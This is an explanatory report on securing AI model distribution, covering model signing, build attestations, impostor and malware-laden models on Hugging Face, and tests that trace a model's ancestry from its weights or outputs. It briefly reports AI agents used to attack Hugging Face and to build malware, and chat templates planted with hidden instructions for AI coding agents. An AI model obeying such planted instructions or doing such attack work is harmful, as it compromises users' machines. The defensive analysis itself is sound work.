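A digital signature depends on two keys, one that the signer keeps private and one that the signer publishes. Anyone can use the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed a file and that the file has not changed since. Software distributors have used digital signatures for decades, but a common tool for signing AI models is recent. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced one in April 2025 on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The project's leaders work at Google, Nvidia and the security firm HiddenLayer.

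### How model signing works

A published model is usually a folder of files, and an attacker could tamper with any of them. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers the whole folder with one signature:

1. The signing program computes a hash of every file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model reads).
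2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash.
3. The developer signs the manifest, using either a private key or a verified identity. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
4. If the developer signs through Sigstore, a free signing service, a public log records the event.
5. Whoever downloads the model runs a program that hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature.

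Sigstore was created because private keys are hard to manage. Developers lose them, and anyone who steals one can sign whatever they like. With Sigstore, the developer logs in through an existing account, and the service issues a certificate linking that identity to a temporary key. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a Sigstore paper, says the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signature in a log, so people can verify it after the certificate expires. A company can monitor the log for models that a rogue employee has signed in its name.

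Harbour Law Tools, the fictional company with the contract-summarising adapter, might publish something like this (simplified, with the hashes shortened):

```
Manifest
  adapter_config.json         SHA-256  77d0...12aa
  adapter_model.safetensors   SHA-256  9f2c...e07b
  tokenizer.json              SHA-256  c5e8...90f1

Signed by           releases@harbourlaw.example
Identity confirmed  by the company's login provider
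```

If someone changes a single number in the weights, the second hash no longer matches and verification fails. If they update the manifest to match, the signature check fails. But they can delete Harbour's signature, or sign the altered folder from their own account, which produces a valid signature. The Sigstore verification command therefore has users specify whose signature they expect. Someone who enters Harbour's address will get an error, but a program that accepts any valid signature will accept the re-signed folder.

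A valid signature therefore proves that a particular person or account vouched for these exact bytes, but not that the model is safe, the signer is honest or the user has good intentions. It doesn't cover the training data or the model's outputs either, as Sharif points out in a draft proposal for signing those too. Nor does a signature on one program cover whatever that program loads next. In November 2026, Waqas reported in *Fake ChatGPT and Claude Apps Use Trusted Software to Load Yoba Malware* that attackers had used signed programs to load a hidden cryptocurrency miner.

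Signatures have an advantage over hashes that a platform displays on its own pages, because an attacker who gained control of the platform could replace both a model and its hash but could not produce the developer's signature. Platforms are realistic targets. Hugging Face confirmed an attack on its own systems in July 2026, which Fadilpašić (2026), in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*, describes as powered by an AI agent.

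### What an attestation adds

A signature identifies who vouched for a file but not how they made it. An attestation is a signed statement about the production process, such as which source code went in and which service turned it into a finished package. The usual framework is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). SLSA's *Build* grades the process as follows:

| Level | Requirement | Protects against |
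|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | None | Nothing |
| Build L1 | A record of how the producer built the package | Mistakes |
| Build L2 | A signed record from a hosted build service | Tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | A build service hardened against interference | Tampering during the build |

A hosted build service, such as GitHub Actions, fetches a project's source code and packages it automatically. At L2, someone who publishes a lookalike package cannot obtain an attestation that names the real project's repository. L3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and from its signing credentials.

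For an AI model, the equivalent of a build is a training run or a conversion between formats. A cloud service could attest that it produced certain weights from a base model with a certain hash. That would be stronger evidence than the pedigree in a bill of materials, because the service would make the claim instead of the uploader. Sigstore describes trusted provenance for machine-learning workflows as a future step. However, people fine-tune and edit many models on their own computers, where no independent service observes the process.

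### A malicious release from a trusted maintainer

The best-known failure of signing in open-source software is the backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the project in 2021 and gradually earned enough trust to become a maintainer. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two releases containing a backdoor. The backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in to servers remotely.

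Jia Tan signed both releases with valid signatures, so a user who checked them would have correctly learned that the files came from the project's maintainer. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in late March because SSH logins on a test system were taking about half a second too long. By then the first bad release had been available for about five weeks, but it had mostly reached test versions of Linux.

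An attestation might have made the attack harder. Jia Tan had put one part of the backdoor, a build script, into the release archives but not into the public source code. If users had required an attestation that a hosted service had built the archives from the public code, Jia Tan would have had to add the script to that code, where anyone could have seen it. But the rest of the malicious code was already in the public repository, disguised as test data, and nobody had noticed it.

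SLSA has since added a Source Track, which records who made each change to the source code and whether it was reviewed. Users can refuse software with unreviewed changes. It is reasonable to demand review from a large company, but a volunteer project with one or two active maintainers may have nobody to review changes. The same is probably true of most derivative models.

### Attacks on the npm registry

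Attackers more often impersonate a maintainer than become one. Their main target has been npm, the registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages. GitHub, which runs npm, says developers publish more than 30,000 packages there each day and that hundreds of new ones contain malicious code. A person reviews each detection before GitHub removes the package, because wrongly flagging even 1% of packages would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day.

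In September 2025 a phishing campaign put malware into 18 packages with more than 2.5 billion weekly downloads between them, according to Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*. That figure is the packages' normal download count, so it is a poor guide to how many people installed the malware. A self-replicating worm called Shai-Hulud appeared the same month, and GitHub learned of it on 14 September. The worm stole credentials from programmers' machines and used them to publish infected versions of other packages. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) reports that GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages. Briefly gives 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions, so GitHub was probably counting versions.

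Checking the publisher's identity would not have stopped a worm that published from the real maintainers' accounts. Attestations could have helped, because a thief using a stolen password on another machine cannot get the project's usual build service to issue one. If the project normally supplied attestations, users who required one from that service would have rejected the infected version.

The response concentrated on credentials. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) told organisations to require phishing-resistant multifactor authentication on all developer accounts. GitHub said it would limit publishing tokens to seven days and urged projects to adopt trusted publishing. With trusted publishing, the registry accepts packages from a named build process that identifies itself with a temporary credential, so there is no long-lived token to steal.

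TanStack, a popular family of web-development packages, was already using trusted publishing and signed provenance when a new version of the worm hit it in May 2026. The attackers exploited a mistake in the project's build settings to run their own code inside its build process and take the temporary credential. They published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to VentureBeat. Within 48 hours the worm had reached 172 packages and 403 versions, including some packages under Mistral AI's name.

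All of the malicious TanStack versions carried a valid attestation, which correctly named the project's repository and build process. VentureBeat described the attestations as Build L3. SLSA (2026) disputes this, arguing that npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2 and that a true L3 service would have blocked the attackers' route. SLSA is defending its own framework, but it cites two specific steps in the attack that L3 requires a service to prevent. The attackers planted files in a cache that a later build used, then read that build's signing credential. SLSA concedes that a user who checked for the expected builder would have found nothing wrong.

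InfoQ reports that outside researchers spotted the malicious packages within about 20 minutes. According to devtake, the files remained available for hours because npm's rules prevented the immediate removal of packages that others depended on. The build runs that released the malware had ended in failure, which could have served as a warning, but nobody had set up an alert for packages published during a failed run.

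GitHub now says that no single security capability can stop such attacks. By July 2026 it had restricted the shared cache and given maintainers the option of approving each release by hand. It had also announced that npm would stop running packages' installation scripts by default. Its automatic update tool now waits until a release is three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. This delay, which does not rely on provenance, would probably have protected more users from the TanStack attack than any check on the attestations.

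### Impostor models on Hugging Face

In 2026, attackers used similar methods against people who download AI models. The clearest impersonation copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes how the copy reproduced the model card almost word for word and told users to run an added script, which installed password-stealing malware on Windows. The copy reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, before Hugging Face removed it. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the copy had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns.

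A publisher signature would have worked well in this case, because the victims wanted OpenAI's model and the attackers could not sign as OpenAI. Copying a genuine OpenAI signature file would not have helped the attackers, because the script they added would not appear in OpenAI's manifest. But every Hugging Face address already names the account that owns the repository. This account wasn't OpenAI's, and the victims either didn't look or didn't know which name to expect. People who overlook an account name will not type a verification command, so the software that downloads the model has to check the signature for them.

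The fake Qwen2 campaign depended even more on automatic trust. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the security firm Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts. The repositories posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2, and users downloaded them more than 32,000 times. One repository accounted for 28,412 of those downloads and contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. The script ran if the user had enabled an option in common model-running software that runs code supplied with a model. The platform's scanners did not flag the script because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and it was ordinary Python code.

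The campaign began in September. After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese platform ModelScope removed the accounts behind the first wave, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. One copy of the main fake was still available when Pluto published its findings in October. The attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000. Pluto warns that download counts do not show how many servers were infected.

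These packages would have failed if the servers had accepted only models that Alibaba had signed. Turning off the option to run a model's own code would also have stopped them, without any signatures, but that setting has not always worked. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) describes a bug, which Pluto disclosed in June, that let a malicious configuration file run code even with the option off. A rule about whom to trust still protects users when a technical safeguard has a flaw like this.

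A smaller campaign on 24 November imitated Meta's Llama. The security firm JFrog found that an AI agent had built the fake model, tested it and accidentally leaked its own keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims. The fake was presented as a third-party fine-tuned version of Llama. Requiring Meta's signature would have exposed it too, but would also have rejected every genuine third-party fine-tuned version.

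That problem is worse for stripped models. On 26 November the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The "victims" in the title are downloads. The result covers only GGUF, a file format popular for running language models on personal computers, so it excludes packages that rely on Python scripts, like the fake Qwen2 models.

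Two of the five files had a Windows trojan attached after the weights, in a place that programs never read. The attacker later changed each file's chat template, a small program that formats each conversation, so that the model would ask users to run a command that activated the trojan. The other three files used the template to give hidden instructions to AI coding agents. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that all five were advertised as "uncensored" and were still online on 27 November.

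Hugging Face had disabled them by 29 November. On that day, Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found one of the files still available through Ollama, with 173 downloads. Cornelißen could identify the model without downloading it because the SHA-256 hash in Ollama's listing matched the one Malspark had published.

A publisher signature would not have warned these victims, because the attackers published the models themselves and could have signed them. The name of at least one suggested that it was a converted copy of another person's abliterated model, but checking it against the original maker's signature would not have helped, because an honest conversion would not match either. Well-known producers and redistributors of stripped models could start signing their files, which would make those models safer for their users without reducing the supply.

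Checks on the file itself are more useful here. Safetensors, another common format for weights, prevents data from being hidden at the end of a file because its loader rejects files with unexplained bytes. Hugging Face could also make the compressed copies itself and attest to them. SLSA describes a similar approach for software, in which independent parties rebuild a package from its source and compare the results. Repeating the training of a large model is expensive, but compressing one is quick and can often be repeated exactly.

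### Should platforms refuse unsigned models?

Provenance tracking works as designed against impostors, but offenders who repackage models for their own use or to sell lose nothing by leaving out the signature. They already know what they have, and the model works equally well unsigned.

That would change if Hugging Face accepted only signed uploads, or if programs such as Ollama ran only signed files. There is a decent case for requiring signatures, since signing takes one command and Sigstore is free. If everyone had to sign, checks could become automatic, and impostors would have a much harder time. A platform could also ban a signing identity along with an account. Many users of stripped models seem to choose whatever is most convenient, so even a modest obstacle might put some of them off.

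It is hard to decide whose signature should count. If any signature is accepted, an offender can sign with a new email account. Sigstore suggests that platforms could sign unsigned models automatically during upload. This would require nothing of hobbyists, but it would only prove which account uploaded the file, which the platform already knows.

A rule that required a verified legal identity would have more effect. People who make adapters of real women without their consent would probably not want their names attached, but neither would many harmless publishers. Ajibode and colleagues found public email addresses for only a small share of Hugging Face's contributors. Sigstore's log is public, so a hobbyist who signed with a personal address would be publishing it permanently. A list of approved signers would be even stricter and would favour large companies over the students and small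 firms for whom open models are most useful.

A signature check in the programs that run models would be easy to evade. Several of the most popular programs are open source, so anyone can remove the check and share the modified version. Even a check that nobody could remove would let through a WormGPT-style service built on an unmodified model, because the original developer's signature would be genuine.

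Refusing every unsigned model therefore seems a poor policy, because a rule loose enough for hobbyists would hardly hinder criminals, and a strict one would exclude many innocent people. A business can already set such a rule for its own machines, where it knows which developers it trusts. For everyone else, a narrower default would be less of a burden. Programs could load unsigned weights but refuse to run code that comes with them, show the publisher's identity before a download, and wait a few days before offering a new repository. A three-day wait would have protected nearly everyone from the fake Privacy Filter, but not from the fake Qwen2 models, some of which stayed up for weeks.

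Hugging Face is well placed to introduce these defaults. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) mentions Nvidia's purchase of the platform. Nvidia engineers helped to write the model signing specification.

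## Tracing a model's ancestry from its weights or outputs

Bills of materials and signatures exist only if someone supplies them, but a derivative model carries evidence of its origin in its weights. Developers start training from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they share a design and training data. Someone who fine-tunes, merges or compresses a model starts from finished weights and usually changes them only a little, so a lineage test looks for remaining similarities to the parent model.

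The tests an investigator can use depend on whether the suspect model's weights are available. Anyone can download a model from Hugging Face and compare its weights with those of a possible parent. A paid criminal service such as WormGPT gives customers only the model's answers, so investigators can test only those unless the police seize the server. Tests on outputs are much less reliable than tests on weights.

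### Comparing weights

The simplest test writes out the weights of each model as one long list and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists:

```
similarity(A, B) = (a1×b1 + a2×b2 + ... + an×bn) / (|A| × |B|)
```

Here a1 to an are the weights of model A, b1 to bn are those of model B, and |A| is the square root of the sum of A's squared weights. Identical models score 1, and unrelated models usually score close to 0.

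Comparing two models' weights by cosine similarity reveals shared ancestry if nobody has disguised either model. A repackager can disguise a language model by consistently shuffling the thousands of units in each layer. The model behaves exactly as before, but its weights no longer line up with those of the original. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, did this to fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and cosine similarity lost more than 93% of its signal every time.

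Their own method, published in August 2026, uses what they call centred residual signatures. A language model is a stack of blocks, and each block has one matrix of weights leading into its hidden units (W_in) and another leading out (W_out). The test has four steps:

1. Multiply the two matrices to get M = W_out × W_in. Shuffling the hidden units reorders both matrices in the same way, so M stays the same.
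2. Remove the part of M that all trained models of this type have in common, which lies along its diagonal. This is the "centring".
3. Compute the cosine similarity between what remains in each block of one model and in the matching block of the other, and average the results.
4. Call the models related if the score is higher than the reference model's score against any independently trained model.

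In symbols, with tr(M) for the sum of M's diagonal, d for its number of rows and I for the identity matrix:

```
R = M − (tr(M) / d) × I
score(A, B) = average over all blocks of cos(R_A, R_B)
```

Thakur and Khoury tested this on small GPT-2-style models with about 30 million weights:

| What happened to the model | Average score against the original |
|---|---|
| Compression to 8 or 6 bits per weight | 0.999 |
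| Merging in a LoRA adapter | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.980 |
| Pruning of 30–70% of the weights | 0.937 |
| Distillation | 0.002 |
| None (an independently trained model) | 0.003 |

Distillation trains a new model to imitate another model's answers. The new model starts from its own random weights, so it inherits the other model's behaviour but not its weights, and the test correctly classifies it as unrelated.

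The method also worked on a few public models with about 7 billion weights. Compared with Llama 2, Meta's chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, a fine-tuned version, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on code, scored 0.336. None of seven independently trained models scored above 0.0004.

The test can only compare models with the same number and width of layers, and it can't show which of two related models came first. If someone blends two models, the score falls as the share of inherited weights shrinks. Someone can also train a model to evade the test. On small experimental networks, lowering the score to the threshold reduced performance by 1.5%, and getting it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%. An offender who knew about the test might well accept the smaller loss.

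### Identifying the direct parent

A platform that has banned one derivative needs to distinguish copies of it from other models in the same family. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (January 2026), Shang, Li and colleagues present a method intended to identify a model's direct parent. They call it lineage attestation, but it is unrelated to the signed attestations that software builders issue.

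The method takes the weights of the supposed parent and child and builds a third model out of the difference between them:

```
change model = parent's starting weights + parent's weights − child's weights
```

The tester gives the same inputs to all three models and converts each model's responses into a vector (a list of numbers). A small neural network, trained on model families with known histories, then combines the child's vector with the change model's. If the child came from that parent, the result should resemble the parent's vector, and the final score is the cosine similarity between the two. For language models, the researchers used 300 questions and collected five responses to each.

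Shang and colleagues detected 97% of true relationships in a family of models based on Llama 3.1 8B, with a false-positive rate of 2%, and 99% in a Qwen2.5 1.5B family, with a rate of 1%. They also detected every fine-tuned version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2, including those made with LoRA, with 2% false positives. Pruning a tenth of the weights before fine-tuning barely affected the image results, while pruning half made detection much worse but also badly damaged the models.

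Distillation was harder to detect. The researchers first had to distil the suspect model back into the parent's architecture, and they tested this on image classifiers. The original was 90% accurate. They detected 76% of cases when the imitation was 65% accurate, and 36% when it was 49% accurate.

Scores fell with each generation. In one family of image classifiers, parents typically scored 0.83–0.88 against their children, grandparents 0.54–0.57 and unrelated models under 0.2. The method needs the parent's starting weights, which developers rarely publish. For Llama, the researchers used Meta's base model as the starting point and treated fine-tuned versions of it as the parents. A platform looking for descendants of a banned derivative could do much the same, since the base model is usually public. But the Llama experiment used only five parents and 22 further fine-tuned models, so the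 2% is a rough estimate.

### Testing whether two models are independent

A similarity score does not give the probability that two unrelated models would match by chance. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, calculate that probability by using the shuffling that defeats simpler tests. If two models started from separate random weights, the order of the units in one has no connection with the order in the other. Shuffled copies of the first model should then resemble the second about as much as the original does. The tester makes T shuffled copies and counts the number, k, that match the second model at least as well as the original:

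```
p = (1 + k) / (T + 1)
```

With 99 copies and no matches, p is 0.01, so unrelated models would produce such a result 1% of the time. A faster version of the test doesn't require making the copies and can give far smaller p-values.

Zhu and colleagues applied these tests to 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. The tests identified all 69 related pairs, and the faster version gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰. One of the related models had received additional training equal to more than a third of Llama 2's original training. The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from Mistral AI, descended from Llama 2.

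The p-value is exact as long as the known model was trained in a standard way, whatever the maker of the suspect model did. A dishonest maker can escape detection by shuffling the model's units, but can't make the test flag unrelated models more often. For shuffled models, the researchers built a more robust test, which pairs up the units of the two models in two different ways and checks whether the pairings agree. This test has no mathematical guarantee, but it separated all the related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones and still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It also identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had reused in a smaller, pruned model.

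### A tool for companies

Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) notes that companies rarely record how they alter the models they download. In April 2026 the networking company Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free program that runs on an ordinary processor. It compares two models or checks one against a database of about 150 base models. The kit first checks the models' published specifications. If those are inconclusive, it computes five measures from the weights, including how the model represents individual words and how the size of the weights varies from layer to layer, and combines them into one score.

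Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, and the kit misclassified four. Cisco reports that it detected every case of ordinary fine-tuning and compression, including when another organisation had renamed the model. The four errors involved drastic changes, either distillation into a much smaller model or a completely rebuilt vocabulary. These seem to be related pairs that the kit missed, which would mean it raised no false alarms. But a test with a true false-positive rate of 5% would have about a one in 18 chance of raising no false alarms on 56 unrelated pairs.

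The errors also show that people disagree about what counts as descent. Cisco counts formal distillation as descent, but Thakur and Khoury treat a distilled model as independent, as do Zhu and colleagues. A platform that bans "derivatives" of a model will have to say whether the ban covers distilled models.

### Tests that need only answers

A model's answers are weaker evidence of its ancestry, because unrelated models can behave alike and fine-tuning can make related models behave differently. When Zhu and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to possible next words, CodeLlama looked less like its parent, Llama 2, than two independently trained models did.

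Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, deal with this by measuring how much agreement to expect from unrelated models. They send the suspect and the possible parent the same T short, random prompts, chosen so that the next word is hard to guess. They record only the first token (a word or part of a word) of each answer and calculate how often the two models agree:

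```
match rate = (number of prompts with the same first token) / T
```

They then calculate how often the suspect matches control models that are not its ancestors. The suspect counts as a descendant only if it matches the possible parent significantly more often than it matches any control. For example, suppose a suspect matches the possible parent on 400 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 300. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 tests.

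Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections of popular models from Hugging Face, one of models with 1–4 billion weights and one of smaller models. With 3,000 prompts, they found 80–90% of the true parents, and 90–95% of the parents they named were correct. By choosing more revealing prompts, they got similar results with about 500. When they tested one suspected parent instead of searching for an unknown one, close to 100% of their positive results were correct. The results depended heavily on the controls, and with four picked at random from the more varied collection, fewer than one in ten of the named parents was correct.

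These were ordinary derivatives made by people who weren't hiding anything, and the results don't show merged, compressed or pruned models separately. A criminal service is harder to test because its seller adds hidden instructions that change the answers, may use a much larger model, and can block customers who send hundreds of odd prompts. A seller who knew about the test could also add randomness to the answers. Unlike the Malla researchers' classifier, though, the test can find that none of the candidates is the parent.

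*Stemma* (2026) comes closer to the conditions of a real investigation. It covers models that run under different settings and requires only written answers from the suspect model. The tester also needs the source model's internal next-word scores, which are easy to get when the source is open-weight. The method still assumes that the seller has not adapted the service to evade the test.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests of whether a text is independent of a particular developer's model. The tests require no access to the service that produced the text, so an investigator could in principle use them on a collection of scam emails. However, they need the developer's training data, which few developers release, and either a lot of text or the retraining of several models. A developer could run them privately for the police, but probably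 only in an important case.

Tests on answers can also mistake a model trained on another model's output for one built from its weights. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared Cisco's kit with a method from the company VAIL that uses models' next-word scores. The study tested Nvidia's Nemotron models, some of which Nvidia built from Alibaba's Qwen. Both methods placed the Qwen-based models unusually close to Qwen, but only VAIL's also placed Nemotron models with Nvidia's own weights closer to Qwen than expected. Nvidia has used Qwen to generate training data, which might explain the difference, but the study could not rule out other causes.

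### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal that a developer deliberately adds. The usual watermark for AI-written text slightly changes how the software chooses each word, leaving a pattern that a detector can find. This suits closed models because the developer runs the software. Someone who runs an open-weight model can skip the watermarking step, so researchers have tried training the pattern into the weights.

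People who change a model's weights may weaken its watermark. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) proposes testing watermarks against quantization, pruning, merging and fine-tuning, but not distillation. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (July 2026) introduces the first watermark for open models designed to survive merging. Earlier studies had merged a watermarked model only with its unmarked original. The new tests also use several fine-tuned models, repeated rounds of merging and three merging methods. Merging with the unmarked original approximated the worst case well, so a developer who publishes both versions makes the watermark easier to weaken.

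Developers can also hide a mark in the weights to prove ownership later. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 survey of such schemes for image classifiers, none of which reliably survived fine-tuning and pruning.

A durable text watermark could link a phishing email to a model without anyone finding the service. However, the developer has to add it before release, so it doesn't help with models already in circulation. Criminals can choose an older or unmarked model, or rewrite the text. According to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), relatively simple changes can remove or degrade such signals, and people can forge them. A forged watermark could make an email look like the product of an unrelated model.

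### How false positives add up

A large share of the models in these experiments were related to one another. In Nikolić and colleagues' larger collection, for instance, nearly three quarters were derivatives. Very few models on a hosting platform would be copies of a banned one, so a positive result there would be much less reliable.

Suppose a platform hosts 2.9 million models, 5,000 of them are altered copies of banned models, and a test detects 90% of the copies. How many of its flags are correct depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate:

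| False-positive rate | Copies flagged | Innocent models flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4,500 | 57,900 | 7% |
| 1% | 4,500 | 28,950 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 4,500 | 2,895 | 61% |
| 0.001% | 4,500 | 29 | 99% |

Shang and colleagues' results for language models correspond to the top two rows. If a platform removed models automatically at those rates, most of the models it removed would be wrongly flagged. At 0.1%, it would have to check about 7,400 flags by hand. That is a lot of work but not impossible, since GitHub already has people review each detection of malware on npm.

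It is difficult to prove that a test is as accurate as the lower rows require. Thakur and Khoury set their threshold for Llama 2 using seven independently trained models. By their formula, this guarantees only that the probability of a chance match is at most one in eight. The real rate is probably far lower, because the gap in scores was so wide. But guaranteeing a rate of at most 0.1% this way would require 999 independently trained models with the same architecture, surely more than exist.

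A second test on the flagged models would reduce the number of false positives. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the 2,895 models that the first test wrongly flagged, only 29 would remain. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because two tests that examine the same weights will make some of the same mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues' exact test can be set to a false-positive rate of 0.001%, but a positive result means only that two models share an ancestor. If a banned model is derived from a Llama model, the test will correctly flag every other derivative of that Llama model.

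### A family match is not evidence of crime

A model's lineage doesn't show how it is used. One popular base model has thousands of lawful descendants, including translation tools, tutoring programs and research models, so learning that a suspicious service runs on a descendant of Mixtral gives an investigator almost no evidence of whether it is criminal. Similarity scores are also little help in identifying abliterated models, which have had their refusals removed. An abliterated model should score close to 1 against its original because the edit leaves most of the weights nearly unchanged, but so will most harmless fine-tuned versions.

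A match with a specific banned derivative is stronger evidence, but the tester has to show that the suspect model is closer to that derivative than to the base model or its other descendants. In Shang and colleagues' Llama experiment, true parent–child pairs scored higher than other pairs about 98% of the time. This result is encouraging, but the experiment was small.

A correct match can still lead a platform to the wrong conclusion. A safety researcher might take a banned model and train it to refuse harmful requests again. Two people could also produce nearly identical models independently by running the same automated tool on the same base model. To identify models stripped of their refusals, a platform would learn more by downloading them and checking whether they refuse harmful requests. Lineage tests could help it decide which models to check first.

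Chang and colleagues use a similarly cautious standard, under which similarity can justify further inquiry, but establishing descent requires documentation from the developer, verification of the actual weights or an authoritative outside analysis.

### What lineage tests can do

Lineage tests can give investigators leads. Suppose the police buy access to a new criminal service and find that its answers match one unusual derivative much better than the base model or its other descendants. They can then check who published that derivative and whether an earlier service used it. Since many brands are short-lived, a shared model might connect an old brand to its replacement. But anyone can download a public derivative, so the police would still need payment records or other evidence to identify the seller.

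The developer of the original model can also use the tests to learn which of its releases people are misusing. It can't recall the weights, but it can take the misuse into account in its next release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that leaving whole technical fields out of the training data can produce safeguards that are harder to undo. To decide whether leaving out a field is worth the loss of useful abilities, a developer would need to know what people do with the derivatives.

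Tracing ancestry is probably most useful for measuring how models spread, since an occasional error matters much less in a count than in an accusation. Casper and colleagues list provenance and forensic methods among the tools for studying how open-weight models are used. Tests on weights would also still work if uploaders stopped naming parent models.

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes mapping all public models as a graph whose links record how one model's weights became another's. Most models have no useful documentation, so researchers would have to infer many of the links from the weights. Comparing every pair is impractical, because 2.9 million models form about 4.2 trillion pairs. At five milliseconds per pair, the time Thakur and Khoury's test took on a very small model, one computer would need more than 650 years. At that speed, comparing each model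 with 150 base models would take 25 days. Real models are much larger, and downloading them all would itself be a serious task, although Hugging Face already has the files.

### The privacy objection

Many people publish models under pseudonyms for lawful reasons. Thakur and Khoury warn that lineage tests could reveal relationships that developers reasonably expected to stay private, and that companies could use them to spy on competitors or make unfounded infringement claims. For example, someone might publish a model under their own name and a derivative for erotic fiction under a pseudonym. A close match between the two models could expose the author, particularly if the parent was obscure, although the test alone would not identify them.

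Although the files are public and anyone may examine them, a searchable map of every relationship between models would make it easy to expose people who had never attracted suspicion. A platform can avoid most of this risk by testing uploads only against a short list of banned models, keeping the results private and deleting any that show no match. Researchers who study the spread of models can publish totals without naming accounts. A complete public map would be more useful for research and for tracing inherited flaws, but would be difficult to build without exposing some of the people who rely on pseudonyms.

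## What happened when dual-use code was removed from GitHub

A hosting platform can use a lineage test to identify copies of a model it has banned. It still has to remove them, and removal matters only if people can't easily get the same model elsewhere. Platforms have little experience of removing AI models, but GitHub has handled complaints about code for well over a decade. Some of that code was dual-use, and a few of the removals were controversial enough that people recorded what happened next.

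### How GitHub takes code down

The best-documented route to removal is a copyright complaint. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law of 1998, a website isn't liable for its users' copyright infringement if it removes the material when the owner complains. Only the copyright owner, or someone acting for the owner, can complain. A woman whose photograph someone has "undressed" with a program on GitHub has no copyright in the program, so she can't use this route to have it removed.

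GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* sets out the procedure:

1. The owner sends a notice, under penalty of perjury, identifying the original work and the copy.
2. If the complaint covers a whole repository, GitHub disables it. If it covers only some files, GitHub gives the developer about one business day to change them.
3. GitHub publishes the notice with personal details removed.
4. The developer can send a counter notice. GitHub then restores the code unless the complainant files a lawsuit within 10–14 days.

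GitHub checks that a DMCA takedown notice is complete but mostly leaves the two parties to settle whether the claim is valid. The DMCA also bans tools that get around technical locks on copyrighted works, and GitHub is more careful with complaints about these. Lawyers and engineers review the claims, and GitHub contacts the developer before removing anything. If the reviewers can't tell whether a claim is valid, the code stays up.

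Copies of a repository under other users' accounts are called forks. Since *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), GitHub has not automatically disabled forks along with the original, and the complainant has to list them. If there are more than 100, the complainant can instead swear that they checked a representative number and believe most of the forks infringe. In one such case, described in Van der Sar's *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub*, the complaint concerned four files in a program that unlocks paid features of a game-cheating app. GitHub disabled the whole network of forks, more than 100,000 repositories, while the original stayed online without the four files.

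Anyone can report a repository for breaking GitHub's rules, which cover malware among other things. Governments can also ask GitHub to remove code that is illegal in their country, and GitHub then tries to block it only there. *Nuances and Challenges of Moderating a Code Collaboration Platform* (Tucker, Coogan and Pace, 2024), an account by GitHub staff, explains that the company can't delete or hide a single file. It does have milder options than disabling a repository, such as requiring visitors to log in, putting a warning in front of the page, or no longer recommending the project.

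### What the totals measure

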